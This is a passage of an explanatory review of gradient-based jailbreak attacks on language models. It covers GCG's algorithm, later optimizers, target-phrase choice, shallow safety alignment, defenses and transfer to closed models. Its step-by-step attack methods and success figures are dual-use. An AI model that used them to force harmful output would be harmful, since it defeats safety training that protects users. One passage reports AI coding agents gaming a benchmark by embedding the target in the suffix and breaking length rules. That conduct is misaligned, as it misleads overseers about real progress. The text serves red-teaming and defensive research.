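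The image attacks succeeded every time, on every model, and needed only small changes to the starting image. LLaVA required the smallest changes, with an average size of 0.86, compared with 2.5 to 3.9 for the others. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable, but these averages differ by a factor of three to five. In one demonstration, the researchers asked MiniGPT-4 for a vile letter to a neighbor. It wrote a polite complaint when given an image of ordinary noise, but an abusive letter when given an attack image.

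MiniGPT-4 is the most informative case because its language model is Vicuna with frozen weights. Its developers trained only part of the component that connects Vicuna to the vision network, so training on images can't have weakened Vicuna's safety training. The aligned model itself produced toxic text when it received the right input vectors.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack may be able to make an aligned language model produce harmful output. They reasoned that the image attacks show that some inputs make these models misbehave, at least in the space of embeddings, and that the brute-force tests show that existing text attacks miss solutions.

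The image results made the conjecture plausible but could not establish it. An image can produce vectors that lie between the embeddings of real tokens, where no text can go, and it gives the attacker far more numbers to adjust than 30 tokens do. A model could therefore be vulnerable to images even if no short text had the same effect. Carlini and colleagues presented the conjecture as something they couldn't prove. Confirming it required a better text attack, which GCG provided within weeks.

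### A harder test that stronger attacks passed

They also asked that future text attacks at least pass their tests before anyone relied on them. A competition held later in 2023, the Trojan Detection Challenge, provided a similar test. The organizers fine-tuned models from Pythia, a family of open language models without safety training, to produce 100 particular strings in response to secret trigger phrases. Each string had ten triggers, so the organizers knew at least ten solutions for every string. Contestants saw all the strings but the triggers for only 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

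*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) compared several attacks by how closely the model's output matched the planted string. GBDA scored 5.6% and ARCA 35.8%, not far from their best results on the brute-force tests. GCG scored 6.8% with its default settings, but the winning team's version reached 98.7%.

That spread within one method matters when interpreting negative results, because a researcher who had run GCG with its default settings would have concluded that it was worse than ARCA. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes how one winning team tuned GCG's settings and cut the average time to force a string from 120 seconds to 17. It also reports that the organizers had trained the models to resist standard attacks such as PEZ and GCG, which may explain why the default version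 did so badly.

The contestants found phrases that produced the right strings, but nobody found the planted triggers. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the best score for similarity to the planted triggers was about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random guesses. The models evidently had many other, unintended triggers. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from a planted trigger, it stayed there only about a third of the time. Otherwise it moved to a phrase that worked even better. Carlini's group had therefore been right to accept any text that produced the target, because even an excellent attack would have failed if it had been required to find the same text as brute force.

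Passing a test of this kind doesn't guarantee a jailbreak. In another part of the competition, Straznickas and colleagues attacked Llama-2, a chat model that Meta had trained to refuse unsafe requests. They often got it to begin its answer with their chosen words, only for it to refuse a sentence later.

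## Greedy Coordinate Gradient and later token optimizers

GCG, the attack that confirmed the conjecture, is AutoPrompt with one change. In each step, AutoPrompt tests replacements at only one position, while GCG tests them at all positions and keeps the best one.

### One step of GCG

Zou and colleagues used a suffix of 20 tokens, which typically starts out as 20 exclamation marks. Each step of the search has four parts:

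1. The program runs the model forward and then backward to get the gradient. For each of the 20 positions, this gives an estimate of how the loss would change with any other token there.
2. At each position, the program keeps the 256 tokens with the best estimates, or 5,120 possible replacements in all.
3. It makes 512 copies of the suffix. In each copy it picks a position at random and puts in a random token from that position's shortlist.
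4. It computes the exact loss of every copy. The copy with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix.

After 500 steps, the program has computed 256,000 exact losses, less than half of the 640,000 single-token changes available at any one step. At the speed Geisler and colleagues measured, a run takes almost an hour on a data-center GPU. Nearly all of that time goes into scoring candidates, since each step needs only one gradient.

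The estimates use the same linear approximation as HotFlip, so they are often wrong. GCG reduces the effect of these errors by drawing at random from the shortlist, which makes the token ranked 200th as likely to be chosen as the token ranked first. At each step it moves to the best of the 512 copies, even when that copy is worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise between steps.

A rough calculation shows why it helps to test substitutions at all positions in each step. Suppose that 19 of the 20 tokens are already about as good as they can be, and that ten of the 256 shortlisted tokens for the remaining position would be a real improvement. AutoPrompt, if it picks a position at random, has a 5% chance of choosing that one at each step. GCG spreads its 512 candidates over all the positions and has a 63% chance of testing at least one of the ten better tokens.

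GCG can also look for a universal suffix by adding up the losses and gradients for several requests, after limiting the size of each gradient so that no single request dominates. It starts with one request and adds another whenever the suffix works on all the current ones. Zou and colleagues found that adding requests gradually works better than optimizing for all of them from the beginning.

### Results on Vicuna and Llama-2

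To test the attack, Zou's group built AdvBench, a benchmark with two parts. The first contains 500 harmful strings, 3 to 44 tokens long and 16 on average. The attacker writes the whole user message and succeeds only if the model outputs the exact string. The second contains 500 harmful behaviors, written as instructions. The attacker adds a suffix to the instruction and succeeds if the model makes any reasonable attempt to carry it out. For the behaviors, the attack tried to make the model begin by agreeing to the request, rather than to produce a specific complete answer.

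The researchers attacked Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the first 100 strings and the first 100 behaviors. They also optimized one universal suffix on 25 behaviors and tested it on 100 others. Every method optimized 20 tokens for 500 steps, and AutoPrompt scored as many candidates per step as GCG.

| Model | Method | Exact strings | Behaviors, a suffix for each | New behaviors, universal suffix |
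| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% | 84% |

AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, jailbroke Vicuna on 95% of the behaviors, and GCG's change to the search added only four points. A month before GCG, ARCA had reached 8% on a version of Vicuna. Most of the difference between 8% and 95% must come from things other than that change to the search, such as the attack's target and the rule for counting a success, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to separate their effects. GBDA and PEZ aimed at the same response openings as GCG and almost always failed, so a good target wasn't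 enough by itself.

GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt was much larger on hard tasks. Making a model produce an exact string is hard because the attacker has to control every token and can't rely on the model to continue after a cooperative start. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded at this more than three times as often as AutoPrompt. It also had a large lead on Llama-2 with a universal suffix.

On Llama-2, GCG unexpectedly did better with a single suffix for all behaviors (84%) than with a separate suffix for each one (56%). A suffix that has to work on 25 requests may be less likely to exploit a quirk of one request that makes the target opening more probable without leading to a real answer. GCG also uses more computation in this setting, since it scores each candidate on up to 25 requests.

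Other groups have had less success with universal suffixes. In *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) report a 27% success rate for GCG with a universal suffix on the same model and benchmark, and 38% with a separate suffix for each request. They used a different judge, which probably explains part of the gap from the earlier result. A later attack's improvement over GCG is therefore more informative when the same researchers ran both attacks.

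### Changing the step and the starting point

GCG left little room for improvement on Vicuna, so most later work has measured progress on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Jia, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested three changes to GCG, separately and together. They ran the tests on 50 requests picked from AdvBench after removing duplicates, with up to 1,000 steps for each request.

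Their first change lets the program replace several tokens in one step. After scoring the candidates, it takes the seven best single-token changes and combines the best two, then the best three, and so on. Improvements at different positions often add up, but not always, so it computes the exact loss of each combination and keeps the one with the lowest. The few extra evaluations raised the time per step from 5.41 to 5.50 seconds.

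The second change is to start from a suffix that already works on an easier request instead of from exclamation marks. The third is to use a different target answer.

| Change to GCG | Success on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Average number of steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54% | 510 |
| Several tokens per step | 72% | 418 |
| Start from another request's suffix | 68% | 180 |
| Different target | 82% | 955 |
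| All three | 100% | 55 |

The new target raised the success rate more than any other single change, but it made the search almost twice as long. The other two changes mainly saved time. When Jia and colleagues combined them without the new target, the success rate also rose considerably, to 92%. Speed affects success when the number of steps is fixed, because a faster search finishes on requests where a slower one runs out of steps.

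A borrowed suffix saves steps only if the attacker already has one. Jia's group first ran up to 1,000 steps on an easy request, then used the resulting suffix for all the others. This makes sense for someone who attacks the same model many times, but it is less informative about how hard the first jailbreak is to find.

### Correcting the gradient

Li's group worked on the shortlist. They looked at why the gradient so often misjudges the effect of a new token, and found part of the answer in how language models are built. A model is a stack of blocks. Each block passes its input on unchanged, along what engineers call a skip connection, and adds the output of a subnetwork, the residual module:

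z_out = z_in + R(z_in)

The backpropagated gradient is the sum of the contributions from both paths. Li and colleagues measured these contributions in Llama-2-7B-Chat during an attack and found that in most blocks they point in partly opposite directions, so they partly cancel.

To see which path mattered more, they changed one token in an attack prompt and recorded the resulting values on each path. They then put these values back into a run on the original prompt, one path at a time. Replacing the values on the skip connection changed the loss far more than replacing those from the residual module. The effect of a token swap therefore seems to travel mostly along the skip connections, and the part of the gradient that comes through the residual modules partly obscures it.

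The fix is to multiply the residual module's contribution by 0.5 during backpropagation. The result is no longer the true gradient of the loss, but it ranks replacement tokens better. With this change, GCG made Llama-2 produce the exact target opening for 72% of requests, up from 54%, and the share of answers judged harmful rose from 38% to 62%. A second correction, which uses the model's internal representation of the prompt at an intermediate layer, raised these figures to 87% and 68%. Both ideas come from research on image classifiers, where attackers similarly had to use one model's gradient to predict another model's output.

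The program scores each candidate exactly, so the candidates don't have to come from a gradient. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) gets them from a diffusion model, a type of language model that learns to restore damaged text. The model generates tokens that fit the surrounding text, so the search stays among texts that look like language.

### Moving the tokens away from the end

GCG puts its tokens after the request. Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SlotGCG*, tested whether that is the best place. For each of 50 AdvBench requests, they inserted five tokens at every possible position (before the first word, between any two tokens, or at the end) and ran 100 steps of GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat for each placement. Putting the tokens at the end never gave the lowest loss.

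This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the end is only one of many possible insertion points. A request with 13 tokens has 14 of them. If all were equally good, the end would be the best in only three or four cases out of 50 by chance, which is not much more than the zero observed.

Testing every placement would take too long, so the full attack puts a dummy token in each possible position and measures the attention to it from the template tokens just before the answer. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on every earlier one. The measurement takes about 0.2 seconds. The attack then distributes its 20 tokens according to these measurements and optimizes them as GCG does.

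| Model | GCG at the end | GCG in several places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 80% |
| Llama-2-13B | 58% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 86% |
| Vicuna-7B | 80% | 86% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 68% | 68% |

Only the Llama models show a large gain in success rate from the placement. On Llama-2-7B, the average number of steps to a success also fell, from 138 to about 40. The placement made no difference to the success rate on Mistral and Qwen, so the gain seems to depend on the model rather than reflect a general weakness of suffixes.

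Carlini's group had found that, on LLaMA, tokens placed before the question worked much worse than tokens placed after it. This is compatible with the finding by Jeong and colleagues, who mostly place tokens inside the request, where they can change how the model reads it. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) also treats position as something the attacker should choose, and considers placing the whole block of tokens either before or after the request.

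### Escaping dead ends

A search that changes one token at a time can get stuck when no single change helps, even if a better suffix is several changes away. Simulated annealing, a standard remedy, sometimes accepts a worse candidate so that the search can escape. It does this less often over time so that the search can settle.

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) modified GCG to choose both the shortlisted tokens and the next suffix at random, with better options more likely to be chosen. On Llama-3.2-1B, the success rate rose from 69% to 74% when every answer without typical refusal phrases counted as a success. When GPT-4o judged the answers, the improvement was within the margin of error. Accepting bad candidates more often made the results worse by both measures.

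Restarting the search can also help when it gets stuck. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, split GCG's 500 steps into ten runs of 30 steps, then continued the four most promising results for 50 steps each. They optimized universal suffixes on 20 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and tested them on 200. The success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 44% to 79% with the same number of steps.

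Much of the gain came from how the program chose among the suffixes it had found, although the title attributes it to breadth. GCG chooses suffixes by their average loss over all the training requests. Xiao's group also considered the loss on the hardest requests and the number of requests with a low loss. When they used these extra measures only to decide which runs to continue, and picked the final suffix by average loss, success was 55%. Using the extra measures for the final choice too raised success to 79%, so the search had evidently found good suffixes that selecting by average loss had missed.

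Xiao and colleagues also ran the attack by Jia's group in this setting. It scored 30% on Llama-2, worse than plain GCG, although it had reached 100% when Jia's group tested it. Jia's group had optimized a separate suffix for each request, while Xiao's group needed one suffix for all of them. A change to the search that helps with one of these tasks can evidently hurt with the other.

### Larger models and more training

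Tan's group also found that GCG worked less well on larger models. With GPT-4o as the judge, it succeeded on 63% of AdvBench requests against a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 40% against one with 1 billion, and 4% against GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion. But the three models also differed in developer and training. The attack was also weak, with 200 steps of 100 candidates each. That makes 20,000 evaluations, less than a tenth of what Zou's group used.

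Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, made a cleaner comparison using three sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5-Instruct. Within ten steps, GCG succeeded on 99% of requests to the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 81% to the 3-billion-parameter model and 73% to the 7-billion-parameter model. To succeed on half the requests, the attacker needed 20 times as much computation for the largest model as for the smallest.

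Most of that factor of 20 comes from the compute needed to run a bigger model. The largest model has about 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the compute for each evaluation grows in proportion, so the number of steps the attacker needs rises only modestly. The attacker still needs more compute overall, but the increase doesn't mean that jailbreaks are 20 times rarer in the larger model.

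Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran GCG on classifiers built from models of many sizes, none of which had safety training. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, however, one model was easier to fool than another with less than a fiftieth of its parameters, and on a task of comparing word lengths, size made no difference. Robustness rose steadily with size only in safety-trained chat models. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each example during safety training. They also found that the attack's success rose smoothly as the attacker used more computation, without levelling off.

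More training doesn't always make a model better at resisting attacks either. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. GCG succeeded on every request with the base model and on 31% after instruction tuning. After two further stages, which trained the model on human preferences and on tasks with checkable answers, GCG's success rate rose to 54%. Extra safety training for another model, Qwen3-4B, raised GCG's success rate from 36% to 67%, though it lowered the rate from 98% to 75% for an attack in which a second language model rewrites the prompt.

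Training a model to avoid one specific behavior makes the search much longer. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, studied this with a harmless rule that the model must never write the word "purple". They trained models on thousands of questions that invite the word, such as what color red and blue make. Afterwards the models avoided the word on nearly all new questions.

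Before this training, GCG needed 20 tokens and 100 steps to make one of the models, a fine-tuned Llama-7B, output "purple". Afterwards it needed at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps. Kim and colleagues then trained the model further on questions with attack suffixes attached, after which GCG needed 300 tokens and 2,300 steps. The attack still succeeded after both rounds of training, and the final model avoided "purple" on only 9% of the attacked questions. Someone who stopped GCG at its usual 20 tokens and 500 steps would have concluded that the training worked.

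Llama-2-7B-Chat was more robust after the same treatment. GCG succeeded against it only when the researchers left its chat template out of the prompt. This fits the earlier evidence that attacks are much less effective when other tokens separate the suffix from the response.

### Optimizers written by coding agents

By 2026 there were more than 30 published optimizers for this kind of search, most of them variants of GCG. *Claudini* gave this collection to AI coding agents and asked them for a better optimizer. Each agent reads the existing code and results, writes a new algorithm, runs it with a fixed amount of computation, checks the loss and repeats the process. The agents don't write attack prompts themselves.

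As a baseline, the researchers tested how well the existing methods could force a model to output ten random tokens. They removed jailbreak-specific features to compare the search methods alone, and used a standard tuning program to look for better settings. The losses below are averages over five models, on targets that neither the agents nor the tuning program had seen.

| Method | Loss with published settings | Loss after tuning |
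| --- | --- | --- |
| PEZ | 11.21 | not reported |
| GBDA | 11.01 | not reported |
| AutoPrompt | 9.24 | not reported |
| ARCA | 7.11 | not reported |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| GCG with the step rule of Jia and colleagues | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| GCG with the halved gradient of Li and colleagues | 3.23 | 2.97 |
| Best algorithm from Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.85 | does not apply |

GCG still beats AutoPrompt in this comparison, three years later, with different models and equal computation. The evidence that GCG's successors improve on it is weaker. Tuning plain GCG's settings lowered its loss to 3.26, about the same as the best successor with its published settings. Some of the progress that papers report over GCG may therefore come from comparing a carefully tuned new method with an untuned old one.

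Claude beat the tuning program's best result in only six experiments, but its algorithms' performance varied by model. Its advantage eventually reached tenfold on Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the models it worked with. The average advantage over all five models was much smaller, and on Llama-2-7B Claude's best algorithms did slightly worse than GCG with its published settings.

The new algorithms did transfer to a quite different task. Meta-SecAlign-70B is trained to follow its user and ignore instructions hidden in other text. The researchers added a 20-token suffix to that other text to make the model output one fixed, harmless word instead of following the user. The best agent-written algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned baseline, although the agents had never worked with this model or this task. Agent-written algorithms also outperformed existing ones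 against an open model that screens messages for safety.

Claude's best algorithm combines the gradient correction from Li's group with a continuous relaxation. Among the published methods, relaxation had performed worse than token swapping, but it performed better once an agent combined it with the right components. Kimi K2.6, an agent from another developer, independently reached the same idea. New ideas were rare, and most were ways to escape dead ends.

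The agents also depended heavily on the collection. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on Qwen was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had all the methods. GPT-5.5, with the same start, mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings and made little progress.

Some agents found ways to lower the loss without improving the search. GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that a 15-token suffix could hold the 10-token target, so it started the search with the target already in the suffix. In another run, after Claude stopped finding real improvements, it made the suffix longer than the rules allowed and started each search from the previous best result. This lowered the loss on the target used during development but didn't help on new targets.

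## Why attacks aim for the opening words of an answer

Jia and colleagues made three changes to GCG, and changing the target answer helped most. The target matters so much because an attacker wants a harmful answer, but a program can't optimize for that directly.

One obstacle is that no single answer is the correct one. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write down the ideal objective, which is to find the prompt x that minimizes

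−log Σ p(y | x)

where the sum runs over every answer y that would count as a success. There are far too many of these to add up. If an answer has 50 places where either of two words would do, it has about 10¹⁵ versions, each with its own probability.

The program could instead let the model write an answer and have a judge score it. But writing a 200-token answer takes 200 forward passes, while computing the token-forcing loss takes one, and a standard GCG run would need an answer for each of its 256,000 candidates. The judge's score also gives no gradient with respect to the prompt, as *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) points out, because the judge normally receives only the finished text.

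### An agreeing first phrase

Zou and colleagues specified only how the answer should begin, with "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. In the pineapple example, the target would be "Sure, here is a reply about pineapples". They had considered targeting one complete answer, but the model might assign a higher probability to other answers, and a target written for one request can't produce a suffix that works on many.

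The probability that an answer opens with a given phrase is the total probability of all the answers that begin with it. A single forward pass can compute this total, which includes jokes and late refusals as well as harmful answers. The loss does not distinguish between them.

Earlier attacks through images had often succeeded by targeting only the first token. Zou's group expected this to fail with text, because a suffix could make "Sure" likely by changing the subject. If the suffix is an instruction to forget the question and tell a joke, the model may well say "Sure" and tell one. Such a suffix scores much worse when the target also repeats the request.

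### How far into an answer safety training reaches

The strategy depends on the model continuing as it began. Models learn from text in which "Here is how to" usually comes before instructions. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training leaves this pattern mostly intact and mainly changes the first few tokens of the output. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment.

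Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96% of 330 harmful requests. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the same requests. But when researchers started the base model's answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", it gave harmful answers to only 2%. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely.

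To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers that another model had written and compared the predictions of the chat model and the base model at each position k:

D_k = KL( p_chat(· | x, y₁ … y_k₋₁) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₁ … y_k₋₁) )

Here x is the request, the y's are the answer so far, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Consistent with this, the chat model went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

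The usual training data would explain this. People who write example answers do not write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. In RLHF, the model gets feedback on its own answers. Once these reliably open with a refusal, the model almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it gets no penalty for what it would write there. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for the same effect. If a harmful opening already makes a harmful continuation very likely, training on refusals produces only small gradients at the later positions.

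Qi's group then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples that ended in a refusal. In half of the training cases, the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model learned to stop partway through such an answer.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 40 tokens supplied, 330 requests | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, same requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

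The training hardly affected the model's general usefulness. It nearly stopped the attack that supplies the opening, but GCG kept half of its success rate on the same requests. This suggests that a suffix does more than produce an agreeing opening, since otherwise GCG should have lost about as much as the other attack.

Work from late 2026 still treats shallow training as the normal case. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment and a decision before its response, which moves the largest effect of training from the opening words to the decision. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and reports that their predictions on harmful requests differ greatly from the base model's throughout the output. Models may also contain information about harm that they don't use. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), when the tokens that open an assistant's turn are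 inserted partway through an answer, the model's internal states reveal whether the text is harmful, and the signal gets clearer further into the answer.

### What a suffix does besides produce the phrase

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) ran GCG 1,200 times on Gemma 2, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters, optimizing each suffix for a single request. They then tried the suffixes on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%, although the loss did not reward success on other requests.

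Many suffixes also helped the attack when the researchers supplied the agreeing phrase themselves. The model gave harmful answers more often with these suffixes than with a row of exclamation marks in their place, even though the suffixes were no longer needed to make the model produce the phrase.

To trace the suffix's effect, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to particular later tokens. The last tokens of the chat template, just before the answer, mattered most. Blocking attention from the suffix to these tokens made nearly every jailbreak fail. Even when the agreeing phrase was already supplied, the same block stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes.

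They also ran the experiment in the other direction, with 300 pairs of attacks. Each pair had one failed and one successful attack on the same request. They copied the output of the attention layers at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. This alone turned most of the failures into successes.

In the tests by Carlini's group, fixed template tokens stood between the attacker's text and the answer. A successful GCG suffix overcomes this obstacle by dominating the input to those tokens. It contributed over 1.5 times as much to the last template token as other kinds of suffix, including hand-written jailbreaks, while the harmful request contributed almost nothing. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to dominate more strongly, with a moderate correlation of 0.55.

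Ben-Tov and colleagues used this to build a defense that weakens the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's message to the template tokens. On a set of attacks that had worked 60% of the time, the defense cut the success rate to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, and it lowered scores on ordinary benchmarks by about two points at most. The test used only suffixes optimized against the undefended models, so it doesn't show how well the defense would work against suffixes optimized to beat it. Most of the analysis also comes from one small model.

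### Agreement without an answer

A low loss does not guarantee a harmful answer. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GCG raised the probability of the target phrase above 60% on another Gemma model. The model wrote the phrase and then completed the answer harmlessly.

Zhu and colleagues measured how often this happens by running GCG 800 times on four chat models, using the standard phrase, and labeling every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a success only if it was complete, realistic and on topic, a stricter standard than the "reasonable attempt" that Zou's group had required. Almost 90% of the attacks failed. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2 rarely refused but often stopped after the opening phrase or gave a useless answer, such as a joke.

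Runs that reached a lower loss had fewer refusals but more empty or useless answers, so the failure rate stayed above 80%. Zhu and colleagues then supplied the opening phrase themselves, which is equivalent to a loss of zero, and most of the answers still failed. Even a perfect optimizer would not have solved the problem. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers had trained the newer models to avoid this phrase, or to correct themselves after writing it.

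The same thing happens with harmless targets. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) optimized suffixes that make a model accept a statement in a document over its own belief. When the target was the statement followed by "because", the model sometimes wrote the statement and then argued against it, and the cases with the lowest loss failed more often. Replacing "because" with a period and the end-of-turn token solved this, since the model stopped before it could retract the statement. Jailbreak attackers can't use this solution because they need the model to keep writing.

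### Fitting the phrase to the model

The standard phrase can also be hard to produce. Llama-3 usually begins its answers with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". When Zhu's group removed "Sure" from the target, GCG reached lower losses and succeeded more often.

Their full method chooses an opening for each model and request. Language models without refusal training write many possible openings, and a program rates each one on how often the target model continues it into a complete answer and how likely the target model is to write it before any optimization. The two ratings often conflict because longer openings lead to better answers but are less likely. The program picks the best compromise, and GCG then runs as usual.

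| Model | Standard phrase | Fitted phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 13.0% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.8% | 54.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.2% | 42.0% |

These results are for suffixes of 20 tokens. Doubling the length to strengthen the search raised success on Llama-3 by 15.1 percentage points with the fitted phrase (from 54.6% to 69.7%), but by only 3.6 points with the standard one (from 12.8% to 16.4%). The judge that helped choose the phrases also scored the results, which could favor the new method, but Zhu and colleagues found similar relative gains with three other judges.

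Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found smaller gains in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*. Fitted phrases had an average success rate of 29%, compared with 25.5% for plain GCG, but they did worse than plain GCG on Llama-3 (25% against 42%). Xiu's group allowed 300 steps where Zhu's group had allowed 1,000, and used a different judge. How much a fitted phrase helps evidently depends on the rest of the set-up.

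### Rewarding the answer itself

Geisler's group, which had earlier adapted gradient descent to text, gave up the fixed phrase as the goal. They maximize the average score that a judge R gives to the model's answers:

maximize E[ R(y) ], where y is an answer drawn from p(· | x)

The judge's score has no gradient with respect to the prompt, but the probability of any particular answer does. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, uses that gradient. The program collects a few answers, has the judge score them, and changes the prompt to make answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

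Suppose the program draws four answers to the question about the weather in Oslo, and only one is about pineapples. The judge scores that answer 1 and the others 0. Each answer's weight is its score minus the average score of the other three, so the pineapple answer gets a weight of 1 and each of the others gets −1/3. The loss is then a weighted sum of four ordinary token-forcing losses, and GCG can minimize it as before.

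At the start of an attack on an aligned model, a random sample of answers usually contains no harmful ones, so the attack has nothing to move toward. Geisler and colleagues therefore don't rely on random answers alone. They use up to four answers: one that begins with the usual agreeing phrase, one random answer, the model's current most likely answer, and the most likely harmful answer it has produced so far. They cut each off at 128 tokens to save time.

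| Model | GCG with the standard phrase | GCG with judged answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

On Llama 3, adding only a random answer to the standard phrase made no real difference. Adding the harmful answers found along the way raised success to 56%, and adding the most likely answer raised it to 73%. In a smaller test, GCG with random token changes beat ordinary GCG when the new objective picked the best candidate, so for this model, better scoring of candidates helped more than the gradient did.

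GCG used the same judge during the search and for the final count, so some of the gain could come from exploiting that judge's mistakes. The gradient-descent version of the attack used a different judge during the search and still improved from 57% to 69% on Llama 3, but only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2.

The new objective also raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 23% against a version of Llama 3 with extra defensive training. The 50% given for this model in the paper's summary covers only requests on which the attack had already succeeded against the ordinary model, and the search started from those earlier answers.

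Xiu and colleagues combine the two approaches. At least once every ten steps, their program draws at least 30 answers from the model under attack, picks the one that best meets several criteria, including harmfulness and relevance, and uses its opening as the next target. With up to 300 steps, this attack succeeded on an average of 98.8% of requests across four models, compared with 47.0% for an earlier attack that uses the same kind of optimizer and a fixed target. The new attack also lengthens the suffix and changes its settings when progress stalls, so the target accounts for only part of the difference.

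### Models that reason before they answer

A model that reasons first writes hundreds of tokens between the template and its answer. To compute the probability that the answer opens with an agreeing phrase, the attacker needs to know the reasoning, which can change with every new suffix. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, considered this computation infeasible when they tested GCG on a 1.5-billion-parameter model they had trained to reason about safety. They aimed for an agreeing phrase at the start of the reasoning instead.

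Under this attack, the model sometimes wrote a harmful answer where its reasoning should have been, ended the reasoning, and then gave a safe answer. At other times it wrote the agreeing phrase and then refused. It still ended its reasoning properly in 69% of cases, and 93% of the answers that followed were safe. Kim and colleagues expect that more computation or a better target would make the attack stronger.

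Larger reasoning models differ widely in how well they resist these attacks. Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) found in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* that Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never continued an agreeing opening into a harmful answer, while two other recent models often did. When Xiu's group removed the limit on steps, their attack succeeded on every test request against all 40 open models they tried, several of which can reason. GPT-OSS-20B took the most rounds, an average of 65 with up to ten steps each, while a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek averaged six.

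## Whether an attack found on one model works on another

GCG needs the model's weights, which the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep secret. An attacker can instead optimize a suffix on an open model and try it on a closed one. If this works reliably, keeping weights secret gives little protection.

Earlier results gave reason to think that an attack found on one language model might work on another. Adversarial images often fool networks they were not made for, and Zou and colleagues cite an early sign that this also happens with text. Jones's group had found short prompts that made GPT-2 produce toxic text, and about half of them also worked on davinci-002, a later OpenAI model.

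Transfer between models is different from universality, the ability of one suffix to work on many requests. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) defines the two separately. A suffix can work on hundreds of requests to one model and fail on every request to another.

### GCG against closed models

Zou's group looked for a single suffix that would work across requests and models by optimizing it on 25 requests and several open models, adding up the losses for every pair of request and model. The gradients can be added only if the models divide text into the same tokens, because each gradient has one entry per token in the vocabulary. Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chat models derived from LLaMA, use the same tokens.

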